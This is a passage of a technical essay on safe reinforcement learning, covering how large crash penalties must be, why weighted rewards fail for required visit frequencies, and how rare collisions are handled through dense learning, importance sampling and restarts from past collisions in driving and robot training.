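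With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold is about 0.11 for $H = 10$ and about 151 for $H = 500$. The agent receives this penalty at every step after the crash, so the total is much larger. The equivalent one-time penalties at the moment of the crash are about 11 and 15,100 points, while an endless run of perfect driving has a discounted return of 100.

The threshold grows so fast because discounting shrinks the penalty for a distant crash. A penalty 500 steps away counts for only 0.7% of its size. This makes the required penalty depend on details that have nothing to do with safety, such as the length of a time step. If a car needs three seconds to stop and its controller acts ten times a second, $H$ is 30 and the threshold is 0.35. At a hundred times a second with the same $\gamma$, $H$ is 300 and the threshold is 19.

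Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, proved a similar result for a wider class of systems. They also showed that above the threshold, the best policy, besides being safe, earns as much reward as any safe policy can. Raising the penalty further does not change this, so in theory a designer who is unsure of the threshold can choose a much larger penalty.

Thomas and colleagues make strong assumptions in their derivation. They assume that each action has only one possible outcome, that every irrecoverable state leads to a crash within $H$ steps, and that the agent never recovers from a crash. They also assume that the agent starts in a state from which it can avoid crashing and that training finds the best policy. The designer has to specify which states count as crashes, but does not have to work out which states are irrecoverable.

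The threshold applies when outcomes are certain, unlike in the earlier example of cutting a corner, where no finite penalty brought the accepted risk to zero. In that example, the agent took a shortcut worth $g$ whenever its crash probability was below $g/C$. If outcomes are certain, that probability is either 0 or 1, so any penalty $C$ greater than $g$ rules out every shortcut that ends in a crash. If a shortcut has a crash probability of one in a million, the same penalty may be far too small.

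### When chance has a say

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to uncertain outcomes in an appendix, but it does not work as written. They call an action too risky if even the best behaviour afterwards leaves a crash probability of at least $p$, and they assume that such an action causes a crash within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. Their condition on the penalty can hold only if $q\gamma^H$ is greater than $p$, but they note that $q$ is never greater than $p$, so no penalty can satisfy the condition.

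A fixed penalty can fail when two actions have almost the same risk. If one leads to a crash in 10.1% of cases and the other in 9.9%, a penalty of 100 per crash separates them by only 0.2 points, which a small difference in ordinary reward can outweigh. A penalty that works everywhere must be large enough to outweigh differences in ordinary reward even at the smallest difference in risk that the agent can face.

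Nangue Tasse and colleagues build this difference into their formula. Every episode in their setting ends at a goal or in an unsafe state, and there is no discounting. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of an unsafe ending as low as possible, which may still be well above zero. Two quantities determine the penalty. The diameter $D$ is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. The controllability, written $\delta$ here, measures how much the agent's choices matter. It is the smallest difference that switching from one policy to another makes to the chance of a safe ending, measured from the state where the switch matters most. (Two equally safe policies would make it zero, so the definition is useful only if such ties are left out.) As long as $r_{\max}$ is not negative, what they call the Minmax penalty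 has the size

$$(r_{\max} - r_{\min})\,\frac{D}{\delta}$$

The reasoning is the same as for the shortcut. Before the episode ends, a riskier policy can collect at most about $(r_{\max} - r_{\min})D$ more reward than a safer one. It also ends badly at least $\delta$ more often, so a penalty $P$ lowers its average return by at least $\delta P$ more. The safer policy has the higher average return once $\delta P$ exceeds the riskier policy's maximum gain.

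The smallest example has four states. From the start, one action leads to an unsafe state, and the other leads to the goal through a middle state. The agent loses 1 point per step. If actions always work, it reaches the unsafe state in one step and the goal in two, so without an extra penalty it chooses the unsafe state. Here $D = 2$ and $\delta = 1$, and any penalty above 2 makes the agent choose the goal.

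Now suppose the first move goes the wrong way 40% of the time, and the agent also gets stuck in the middle state 40% of the time. The careful choice ends safely in 60% of episodes and the other choice in 40%, so $\delta$ falls to 0.2 and the Minmax penalty rises to 10. If the first move goes wrong half the time, the choice makes no difference to safety, $\delta$ is zero, and no penalty can help.

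The Minmax penalty is better read as an upper estimate that covers the worst combination of rewards. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that it is exact, meaning that any smaller penalty gives an unsafe policy, but this is not true in general. In the example with the 40% error rate, calculating the two returns shows that a penalty of about 2.7 is enough. In their own tests on this problem, some penalties below the Minmax value still produced the safest policy.

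Under this definition of safety, an agent whose penalty is above the Minmax penalty will accept a route ten times longer to reduce its crash probability from 5.1% to 5.0%. The definition also excludes policies that never finish, such as staying parked. In driving, staying parked is usually the safest thing to do, so a designer who used this approach would need to decide how to handle it.

### Letting the agent estimate the penalty

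Few designers could calculate $D$ or $\delta$ for a real robot. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore let the agent estimate the penalty from the state values it already predicts. During training, the algorithm records the highest and lowest predictions so far and uses the difference between them as the penalty for the next unsafe ending. The researchers leave out $\delta$, arguing that accidents lower the predicted values and so raise the penalty anyway.

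The penalty can only grow, because the algorithm keeps the highest and lowest values recorded so far. If the network badly overestimates a state's value even once, the penalty stays too large. The penalty can also cause its own growth. When the agent keeps reaching a state from which a crash is certain, the predicted value there approaches the penalty, which lowers the recorded minimum and makes the next penalty larger.

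In a small grid world with a patch of lava, the agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, lost 0.1 per step, and had a quarter of its actions replaced by random ones. With fixed penalties near zero, agents ended episodes early in the lava, and penalties near 5 made learning slow. The estimated penalty fell between these extremes and gave a good balance between avoiding the lava and learning quickly. It also grew when more actions were random, as the formula predicts, although the agent then fell into the lava more often because it started next to the patch.

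Nangue Tasse and colleagues ran a harder test in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. A small robot had to drive to a goal among hazards, and they changed the task so that any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. They compared TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, with two constrained methods whose collision limit was zero, and with TRPO using the estimated penalty. Over ten runs, standard TRPO and both constrained methods failed fairly often because they took short, risky routes to collect reward quickly. TRPO with the estimated penalty failed far less often but earned a lower return.

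This is good evidence that a penalty of −1 was too small for the task. It is weaker evidence against limits, because a limit of zero is hard to train with and the designer of a constrained method would often choose a looser one. The method also treats every unsafe ending as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues contrast breaking a vase with hitting a baby and suggest scaling the penalty by severity, but the designer would then have to choose weights again.

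### A third of the time in each of two regions

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues study a robot that has to monitor two regions. Their smallest version has three places: a base, region 1 and region 2. From the base, the robot has to move to one of the regions. From a region, it can either stay for another step or return to the base. The designer wants it to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base.

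Under one good policy, the robot picks between two moves with equal probability at every step. From the base it goes to one of the two regions, and from a region it either stays or returns to the base. In the long run, it spends exactly a third of its time in each of the three places. No policy can do better, since the two regions already take up two thirds of the time.

To get this behaviour from a weighted reward, the designer gives the agent 1 point for each step at the base, $\lambda_1$ for each step in region 1 and $\lambda_2$ for each step in region 2. The table shows what the best policy does under different weights, in long-run shares of time.

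| $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_2$ | Best behaviour | Base | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Return to the base at once | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | Alternate between the base and region 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | Stay in region 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | Stay in one region | 0% | 100% or 0% | 0% or 100% |
| 1 | 1 | Anything | any | any | any |

In the first row, the robot earns the same reward in both regions, so the even split is only one of many equally good splits. Whatever the split, the robot spends half of its time in the two regions combined, which is less than the required two thirds. With unequal weights, the robot never has a reason to visit the region that gives less reward. When both weights are exactly 1, the robot earns 1 point per step wherever it is, so the coin-flipping policy is among the best, but so is staying in region 1 forever.

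Neither a finer search over weights, like Roy and colleagues' search of 343 combinations, nor a different reward for each place and action would help here, because an ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy without randomness. In the monitoring problem, a policy that does not randomise and depends only on the robot's current place always makes the same choice at the base, so it never visits one of the regions. Any reward that makes coin-flipping optimal must therefore also make some unacceptable policy equally good.

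### Why the right multipliers are not enough

A constrained method would set both weights to 1, which is in a sense correct. Subtracting the required thirds from the weighted reward leaves $1 - \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{3}$ per step, which is the largest share of time the robot can spend at the base. The weights therefore determine how well the best policy does, but not which policy it is.

The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even with any strategy, but if she always plays rock, he can switch to paper and win. Only mixing all three moves equally protects her if he changes strategy. In the same way, a constrained agent needs a policy that would remain good if the multipliers changed, and training with fixed multipliers does not favour such a policy.

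Whether training settles depends partly on how fast the policy and the multiplier change relative to each other. The blog post uses a problem with one state and two actions, in which the agent has to take the higher-cost action at least half of the time. When the policy changed quickly and the multiplier slowly, the policy kept swinging between always and never taking that action. With the speeds reversed, the policy settled near taking it half of the time, though slowly and with large swings on the way. According to the post, nearly all papers that use two speeds update the multiplier more slowly. Roy and colleagues also did this and still got usable game characters, so the swings do not ruin every application.

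Some designers would rather avoid random behaviour, since it is hard to explain or reproduce, but restricting the search to policies without randomness does not make the problem easier. The blog post proves that even checking whether such a policy can satisfy a set of limits is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

A robot with a memory, however, doesn't need randomness. It could repeat the sequence base, region 1, region 1, base, region 2, region 2, which gives each place two steps out of six. To follow this sequence, the robot has to remember which region it visited last and whether it has already stayed a step, since it can't work these out from its current place alone.

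### Multipliers the agent can observe

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues provide this memory by making the multipliers part of the state. During training, the agent observes its position and a randomly chosen pair of multipliers, and it learns the best behaviour for every pair. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a slightly larger observation. For example, the trained agent heads for region 2 when $\lambda_2$ is the larger multiplier.

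The multipliers then keep changing after training, by the same rule that the constrained game characters used during training. Each region's multiplier starts at zero. After each stretch of steps, it changes by $\eta$ times the shortfall, which is one third minus the share of that time the robot spent in that region.

Suppose $\eta = 0.5$ and the robot spends the first stretch alternating between the base and region 1. Region 2 gets no visits, so its multiplier rises to 0.17, and the robot alternates between the base and region 2 in the next stretch. As long as the robot keeps returning to the base, the two regions together get fewer visits than required, and the multipliers drift upwards. Once a multiplier passes 1, the robot stays in that region for a whole stretch, which brings the multiplier down.

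Each multiplier tracks how much more time the robot needs to spend in a region. The game characters could similarly observe how often they had broken each limit so far.

In a test with stretches of ten steps, the agent's policy in region 1 jumped between always staying and always leaving. Neither behaviour solves the problem, but the average share of time in region 1 was exactly a third. A standard constrained method, which adjusts the policy and the multipliers together, showed the same jumps. Its multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 stretches of training, but the policy took about 8,000 more to switch, because the agent had to relearn the behaviour each time. Whenever an engineer stops such training, the result is one of the two bad policies.

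Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that their agent meets every requirement in the long run with probability one, and that its reward comes close to the best possible if $\eta$ is small. The proof assumes that some policy exceeds every requirement and that the agent has learned the best behaviour for each set of multipliers. They tested the method on a continuous 10 by 10 area where the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 test runs met all four requirements over 200,000 steps.

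The guarantee covers only the long-run average. A patrol robot could leave a region unvisited for hours and make up for it by visiting more often later, so a designer who cares about the longest gap between visits would have to limit that gap directly.

### Absolute avoidance and required frequencies

The same problem appears with collisions once the designer allows some of them. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the agent can stay safe and earn nothing, or take an action that earns a point and always ends in failure. Under the permitted level of risk, the best policy takes the risky action with probability 0.1. The agent always takes that action if the penalty for failure is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability from 0 to 1 gives the same return.

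When the limit is zero, the designer wants the agent never to take the risky action, and every penalty above 10 achieves that.

For a collision limit of 1%, a large penalty is still a workable fallback. If the agent can avoid collisions completely, a high enough penalty makes it do so, which satisfies the limit. The agent gives up any reward it could have gained by using the permitted 1%, but most designers would not mind. The monitoring problem has no such fallback because its two requirements compete. A robot that always stays in region 1 exceeds one requirement but fails the other completely.

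Weights are most likely to fail when the designer has several requirements that pull the agent in different directions and no single fixed behaviour can satisfy them all. A large penalty is a safe way to enforce a single requirement such as "stay out of lava". But there may be no suitable weights for a combination such as "visit the charger often enough, visit the door often enough, and otherwise work".

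Some hard requirements, however, can leave no best policy. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) studied systems that switch between an experimental controller and a trusted backup. They show that if some policy can meet the requirement never to enter an unsafe state, then there is a best policy that meets it without memory or randomness, and a modified reward can recover this policy. When the requirement is to reach a target eventually, there may be no best policy. For example, if a robot earns a point for every step before it docks but must dock at some time, docking one step later is always slightly better.

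### The dispute over the reward hypothesis

These examples bear on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Nangue Tasse and colleagues cite it as a reason to look for a better reward instead of adding a separate cost. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver and others made the related proposal that maximising reward in a rich environment could produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. This is mainly about what an agent could learn, and it could be true even if some preferences were impossible to write as a reward.

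Several papers have shown that some preferences cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. Abel and others, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, developed methods that determine when no such reward expresses a given task. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, showed that a class of problems that includes constrained ones cannot be stated with a reward that stays the same over time.

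In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examined three kinds of task: tasks with several objectives, tasks where the designer cares about risk as well as the average, and what they call modal tasks. A modal task concerns what the agent could do, such as always being able to return to where it started. They found that most tasks of each kind cannot be expressed with a single reward. Avoiding an unsafe state above all else is one of the exceptions, under the assumptions given above.

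Defenders of the hypothesis can reasonably reply that the state was too small. If the robot's memory counts as part of its state, a reward can give it 1 point for each correct step in the six-step sequence, and the monitoring problem becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. But the designer then has to know the solution before writing the reward. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also train their agent on an ordinary reward. But the agent divides its time correctly because of the rule that updates the multipliers, and it does not choose that rule to increase its reward.

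The disagreement is therefore partly about what the hypothesis means. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. The monitoring problem suggests one such condition, because the robot's designer strictly prefers a coin flip to both of its outcomes, and an agent that maximises expected reward never can. In practice, a designer also needs to be able to write the reward down without solving the problem first, and for required frequencies she often can't.

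### Why a sufficient penalty may still fail in training

Every threshold above describes the best policy, which training may not find. Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems. For $H = 500$, the value of a crash is about −15,100, while the values of all safe states lie between 0 and 100. A network that has to fit both may be too inaccurate to tell a state worth 60 from one worth 61, a kind of difference that matters for the task. Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, even though theory puts no upper bound on the penalty.

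Thomas and colleagues observed this trade-off. Their algorithm learns a model of how actions change the environment and uses it to simulate ten steps at a time, so the agent can encounter some crashes in simulation before they happen in the environment. It computes $C$ from the threshold and the largest and smallest rewards seen so far. When they fixed $C$ by hand instead, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slowed learning of the task.

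Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm on four simulated robots. Three had to avoid falling over, and the fourth had to keep its head off the ground. Averaged over five runs, the algorithm earned at least as much reward as several constrained methods and had a fraction of their violations, though not zero. The theory requires the agent to plan for the worst outcome possible under its model. They used the average outcome instead, because planning for the worst made the agent too cautious and seemed to harm exploration. They also chose $H = 10$ mainly because it worked slightly better than 5. If some falls take 30 steps to unfold, the threshold for rewards between 0 and 1 is 0.35, and a penalty computed for ten steps is only a third of that.

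Even a sufficient penalty prevents only the behaviour it penalises, so raising the contact penalty from 0.2 to 5 did not make Hao's arm stay farther from the pillars.

Finally, the penalty affects learning only through crashes that the agent experiences or simulates. If a robot trains for 10,000 episodes and never hits or simulates hitting the one doorframe it misjudges, a penalty of 15,100 for hitting it has no effect on what the robot learns.

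## Why collisions are hard to learn from when they are rare

Suppose a simulated car crashes in one episode out of 10,000, and the learning algorithm updates the policy after every 1,000 episodes. The probability that such a batch contains no crash is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.90$$

About nine updates in ten therefore use no crash data at all, however large the penalty is.

Even measuring the crash rate takes a lot of driving. If the car crashes with probability $p$ and the designer runs $n$ episodes, the measured rate typically differs from the true one by a fraction of about

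$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

Here $np$ is the expected number of crashes. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 crashes, or a million episodes. If the car crashes half as often, it takes two million. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, emphasise that as a car drives better, it produces fewer of the events it could still learn from.

### Noise in the policy gradient

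Many algorithms improve a policy by estimating its gradient, the direction in which to adjust each of the network's weights to raise the return. The estimate is an average over a batch of episodes. Suppose one episode in 10,000 has a crash, which pushes a particular weight by 1 unit, and all other episodes leave that weight alone. The correct average push is 0.0001 per episode. A batch of 1,000 episodes without a crash gives an estimate of zero, and a batch with one crash gives 0.001, which is ten times too large. The typical error for a batch of this size is about 3.2 times the correct value.

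In practice, uneventful episodes also push the weight up or down roughly at random, and these pushes cancel only on average. If each is as large as the push from a crash, the typical error rises to about 316 times the correct value.

Liu and Feng prove a general version of this. Divide the data into rare events, with probability $p$, and normal events that contribute nothing to the gradient on average. Assume also that the squared size of a push does not depend on which kind of event it came from. Then

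$$\frac{\text{variance using all the data}}{\text{variance using only the rare events}} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}$$

Variance is the square of the typical error. In the example, leaving out the uneventful episodes reduces the variance by a factor of 10,000, from $316^2$ to $3.2^2$.

Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity. They measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, so the ratio above grows tenfold whenever the events become ten times rarer. The ratio can grow even if the absolute noise does not. In the example, the correct push shrinks as crashes become rarer, while the noise from uneventful episodes stays the same.

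Leaving out the uneventful data also doesn't produce more crashes. The remaining error of 3.2 times the correct value comes from having too few crashes, and reducing it to 10% would again take a million episodes. To do better, the designer needs more crashes per thousand episodes, either by changing where episodes start or by making the surroundings more dangerous.

### Where training episodes start

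Marzari and colleagues attribute some of the noise to uniform restarts. In the earlier example, one start in 200 put the robot at a narrow gap that it misjudged one time in ten, so 10,000 episodes produced about five collisions. If those starts were split equally among 50 tight spots instead of one, all five collisions would have about an 81% chance of happening in different spots.

This matters because the agent has to compare actions. It needs about 220 attempts at each of two actions to tell a 10% collision rate from a 5% one. If only one episode in 10,000 starts at a given tight spot, that would take over four million episodes. Real training needs fewer, since the robot also drives into tight spots from elsewhere and a neural network can apply what it learned at one doorway to a similar one. If half of all episodes began at the tight spots instead, 10,000 episodes would include 100 starts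 and about ten collisions at each spot.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, had treated a spread-out restart distribution as a help. They were concerned with an agent that always starts in the same place. Such an agent may stop improving because it never visits the states that a better policy would use. Suppose training has reached a point where, averaged over the states the agent visits in training, no other policy offers an expected advantage of more than $\Delta$ per step. The agent's return is then below the best possible by at most

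$$\psi(\pi^*) - \psi(\pi) \ \le\ \frac{\Delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}\ \max_s \frac{d_{\pi^*}(s)}{\rho(s)}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy, $d_{\pi^*}(s)$ is the discounted share of time it spends in state $s$, and $\rho(s)$ is the probability that a training episode starts there. The last factor, the distribution mismatch, is large if the best policy spends much of its time in a state where training episodes rarely start.

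Suppose the best policy spends 10% of its time at a doorway. If no training episode starts there, the mismatch is infinite and the bound is useless. If the doorway is one of 200 equally likely starting regions, the ratio for the doorway is $0.1/0.005 = 20$. But the bound doesn't show how many episodes the agent needs to make $\Delta$ small, and rare collisions make that number large.

Uniform restarts are therefore a good choice for an agent that would otherwise never leave its corner of the building, but less suitable for one that already gets everywhere and keeps misjudging a few doorways. A designer can get most of the benefits of both wide coverage and practice near collisions by starting a share $\varepsilon$ of the episodes near past collisions, as Marzari and colleagues do in ε-retrain, and the rest uniformly. Every state keeps at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its uniform probability, so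 the mismatch can grow by a factor of at most $1/(1-\varepsilon)$, which is 2 if half of the episodes start near past collisions.

Earlier methods also restarted agents from chosen states, but to raise the return. The *vine* version of the TRPO algorithm resets the agent to states that its current policy has visited and runs several continuations from each. This makes comparing actions less noisy, but Marzari and colleagues object that it takes many extra runs for every update. Go-Explore, by Ecoffet and others, stores promising states and goes back to them to explore further. Neither method looks for states from which the agent broke a preference, and both usually need a simulator that can be reset to a chosen state.

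### Leaving out the uneventful steps

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to deal with rare crashes in driving. The learning agent is the traffic around a self-driving car, not the car itself. The traffic learns to put the car into dangerous situations so that engineers can find out how often the car crashes.

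Dense reinforcement learning, as they call their method, uses only the steps at which the agent's choice matters. They define a state as uncritical if every action there has the same expected outcome:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = V_\pi(s) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

A state is non-critical, for example, when the nearest vehicle is too far from the test car to affect the probability of a crash. The algorithm deletes non-critical states from the training data and connects each critical state directly to the next one.

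The deletion leaves the average gradient unchanged. At each step, an action pushes the network's weights by its value times the gradient of its log-probability, written $\nabla \log \pi(a|s)$. In an uncritical state all the values equal $V_\pi(s)$, so the average push is

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,V_\pi(s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a|s) \;=\; V_\pi(s)\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a|s) \;=\; V_\pi(s)\,\nabla 1 \;=\; 0$$

The probabilities of the actions always add up to 1, so their sum has no gradient. Individual samples from non-critical steps still push the weights, but only at random, so removing them reduces noise without changing the average update. Feng and colleagues therefore call the gradient estimate unbiased. If a fraction $f$ of the steps is critical, they show that the variance falls to at most $f$ times its original value, provided the squared updates are about equally large at critical and other steps.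 They argue that this is true early in training, when the network's weights are still random.

Connecting the critical states also helps the network that predicts future reward. Nearly all rewards in this task are zero until a crash, and the network's first predictions are random. An ordinary algorithm has to pass information about the crash back through hundreds of these random predictions. In one crash that the trained traffic caused, a vehicle cut in and forced the car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle made the lane change that led to the crash. The dense version skips the 28 non-critical steps between these two events.

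Feng and colleagues tested the effect on a simulated three-lane highway. The agent controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the car and received +20 if the car crashed and 0 otherwise. They used the same algorithm to train one version on all the data and another only on the critical steps, which excluded 80.5% of the episodes entirely and 99.3% of all steps. The version trained on critical steps learned to cause crashes, while the version trained on all the data made no progress from the start.

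This is strong evidence that uneventful data can prevent learning, but the proof relies on the condition $Q_\pi(s,a) = V_\pi(s)$, which nobody can check exactly in a traffic simulator. Feng and colleagues instead use a deliberately high estimate of the probability that the car will crash within a short time, such as one second, and treat a state as uncritical if that estimate is low enough. If the estimate misses a manoeuvre that made a crash more likely several seconds later, the algorithm deletes that step and the gradient becomes biased.

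### Making crashes common and weighting them down

Another way to get more crashes is to make dangerous events artificially common in the simulator and correct for this afterwards. The correction is called importance sampling. If $P(x)$ is the natural probability of an episode $x$ and $q(x)$ its probability in the altered simulator, then for any quantity $f$

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[f(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

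Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb steps into the road once in 10,000 encounters, and the simulator raises this to once in 10. Each encounter where the pedestrian steps out then gets a weight of $0.0001/0.1 = 0.001$. A batch of 1,000 encounters contains about 100 of these events, where it would normally contain none, and the weighted average is still correct in expectation.

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) brought this idea into reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*. They assumed a simulator in which the designer can change the probabilities of rare events, and proved that algorithms for estimating a policy's value still converge when they use the weighted data. They also assumed that rare events happen independently of the agent's actions, which fits a burst tyre or a pedestrian who steps out whatever the car does, but not a crash the car causes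 by misjudging a gap.

Feng and colleagues use the same correction to measure how often the car crashes. In their basic test, a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.321% of episodes with the trained traffic and in 0.0000158% with natural traffic, so the trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times more common. Weighting each crash by $P(x)/q(x)$ brought the estimate back to the natural rate, within the precision of the experiment.

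The table shows how many tests they needed before the margin of error on the crash rate was 30%.

| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, 400 m, two lanes | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated highway, 25 km, three lanes | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
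| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the test tracks, a real car drove among virtual vehicles. Feng and colleagues used simplified models of natural traffic because even the accelerated test would otherwise have taken around 10,000 runs with a physical car. The speed-ups of over 100,000 times in these tests may therefore not carry over to realistic traffic, and a factor of one or two thousand is a safer estimate.

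In the first row, crashes became 20,000 times more common, but testing became only 2,100 times faster because the weights add noise. Natural traffic produces about 30 crashes in 190 million tests, while the trained traffic produces about 290 in 91,000. Some of those 290 crashes have much larger weights than others, so it takes roughly ten times as many crashes to reach the same precision.

The weights can become much noisier than this because an episode's weight is the product of the ratios at all its steps. Suppose the altered simulator makes each step's ratio either 0.9 or 1.1, with equal probability. The average weight is 1 for any episode length, but the average squared weight is $1.01^{100} \approx 2.7$ after 100 steps and $1.01^{1000} \approx 21{,}000$ after 1,000. A handful of long episodes would then dominate the estimate. Feng and colleagues limit this problem by letting only one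 vehicle deviate from natural behaviour, and only at critical moments, so the ratio is exactly 1 at every other step.

The altered traffic must also be able to produce every kind of crash that natural traffic can, because no weight can correct for crashes that never occur. Feng and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they collected training data with the same traffic policy they were improving. The policy produced more and more crashes during training, but the finished test underestimated the car's crash rate. If the policy misses a manoeuvre that would cause a crash, it never generates the data that would reveal the omission. They fixed this by collecting the data with an unchanging policy that made a dangerous manoeuvre with a probability of 1%.

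### What happens without the correction

An agent that trains without weights on the altered simulator learns a policy suited to a world with too many near-crashes. Suppose braking for a pedestrian at the kerb loses 1 point and hitting the pedestrian loses 1,000. At the natural rate, driving on hits the pedestrian one time in 10,000 and so loses 0.1 points on average, which makes driving on the best policy. At the training rate of one in ten, driving on loses 100 points on average, so the agent learns to brake for everyone standing near a road.

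Oversampling the event 1,000 times has the same effect here as multiplying the penalty by 1,000. Many designers would welcome some of the resulting caution, but a designer who wants a penalty of a million can write that into the reward directly. If she oversamples without noticing the equivalence, she no longer knows what penalty her agent trained with.

Changing only where episodes start does less damage. A robot that starts more often at a narrow doorway still faces the same consequences when it drives through, so the value of each action there is unchanged under a given policy. In principle, a policy that is best from every state is also best under any distribution of starting states. A network of limited size may have to trade off performance between states, and will then tend to do better in the states that appear most often in training.

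However, restarts can mislead an agent that can't observe everything that matters. Suppose the designer often restarts a car just before a child runs out from behind a parked van. The car can't see the child, so it learns only that vans are dangerous, and it overestimates the danger of every van by as much as the restarts overrepresent hidden children. Restarts also distort measurements taken during training. If half the episodes begin near past collisions, the collision rate in training will probably be higher than in ordinary use, and a Lagrange multiplier adjusted using that rate will make the agent more cautious than the stated limit requires.

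### Training the car itself

Feng and colleagues did not train the car with the near misses their traffic generates, but left that for future work. Some later work still concerned the traffic. For example, *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), which also aims to test a vehicle, combines both ideas above by starting episodes in critical states and deleting uncritical states.

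Dense learning does not transfer directly to the car, because a car normally gets reward for more than avoiding crashes. On an empty road, accelerating may not change the probability of a crash, but it changes when the car arrives. The actions therefore have different values, so the step is critical, and deleting such steps would leave the car without data on ordinary driving. Liu and Feng acknowledge that rare events are hard to define and that the definition depends on the task. The method probably suits a car that already drives well and only needs to improve its behaviour in emergencies.

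The Michigan group has since trained vehicles as well, using data from both crashes and near misses. University of Michigan Engineering's news release *Self-driving cars* (2026) describes the study, which was published in Nature Communications. Henry Liu, who also worked on the 2023 method, describes a "seesaw problem" in which engineers retrain a car to fix one fault and another appears. His group found that training worked better with near misses included, although the usual instinct is to add more crash data.

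One reason is that near misses were about a thousand times more common than collisions in the group's simulations. At that ratio, if a car crashed in one episode out of 10,000, near misses would occur in one out of ten, and a batch of 1,000 episodes would contain about 100 of them.

The agent can also learn from near misses which actions avoid crashes. Suppose that in some emergency, braking leads to a crash 5% of the time and swerving 50% of the time. In a data set made up only of crashes, both actions always end in a crash, so the agent can't tell that braking is better. Dense reinforcement learning avoids this problem by choosing data by state rather than by outcome, so it keeps the critical moments that ended well along with those that ended badly.

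The group claims a 90% improvement in the vehicle's safety performance in tests at Mcity, the university's test track. This is encouraging, but the news release does not give the number of tests or the crash rate before and after. The Center for Connected and Automated Transportation's *Self-driving cars*, a summary from one of the study's funders, adds that the method generates and prioritises the most valuable situations in simulation. Neither account mentions whether the training corrects for overrepresenting these situations, so it isn't clear whether the car also became more hesitant in ordinary traffic. If the improvement means the car crashes a tenth as often, the next round of training will need ten times as many ordinary episodes to collect the same number of crashes.

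Several other projects create dangerous scenes for the car to train on. *CurricuVLM* (2025) criticises fixed sets of such scenes because they do not adapt as the agent improves. It instead uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, to observe where the agent fails and design its next scenes accordingly. *SPHINX* (2026) similarly argues that generated scenes should be plausible and target the reasons a particular policy fails. World Engine, a project by OpenDriveLab, reconstructs failures and reruns them many times with controlled variations. Its developers say the main uncertainty is whether a model trained on synthetic scenes drives better on real roads.

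Liu and Feng are also hopeful about agents that can learn from fewer examples. People typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, and most do so without crashing. Liu and Feng suggest that large language models and vision-language models could supply some of the general knowledge that lets people learn so quickly, but caution that these models still produce false information.

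## Restarting the agent where it collided: the ε-retrain method

An agent that collides in simulation has found a dangerous situation by itself, and the designer can send it back there to practise. Marzari and colleagues built the ε-retrain method on this idea and presented it at the AAMAS conference in 2025. Their algorithm stores the situations in which the agent broke a preference and starts a large share of later episodes in or near them.

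### From a collision to a new starting point

The method runs on top of an ordinary learning algorithm and needs a cost signal. When the signal turns positive at step $t$, for example because of a collision, the algorithm does the following:

1. It takes the previous state, $s_{t-1}$, and replaces each number in it with an interval of width $\omega$. The result is a small box of similar states, the retrain area.
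2. It compares the new box with the areas already in its store. If every interval of a stored area lies within a distance $\beta$ of the matching interval in the new box, it merges the two.
3. It stores the new or merged area.

At the end of each episode, with probability $\varepsilon$, the algorithm starts the next one from a random state inside a randomly chosen stored area. Otherwise, or if no areas have been stored yet, it picks a starting state from the whole state space, as in ordinary training.

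The probability $\varepsilon$ begins at 1 and falls in a straight line. With the settings that worked best for Marzari and colleagues, it reaches 0.5 after three quarters of training and stays there:

$$\varepsilon = \max\left(1 - \frac{0.5\,n}{0.75\,N},\ 0.5\right)$$

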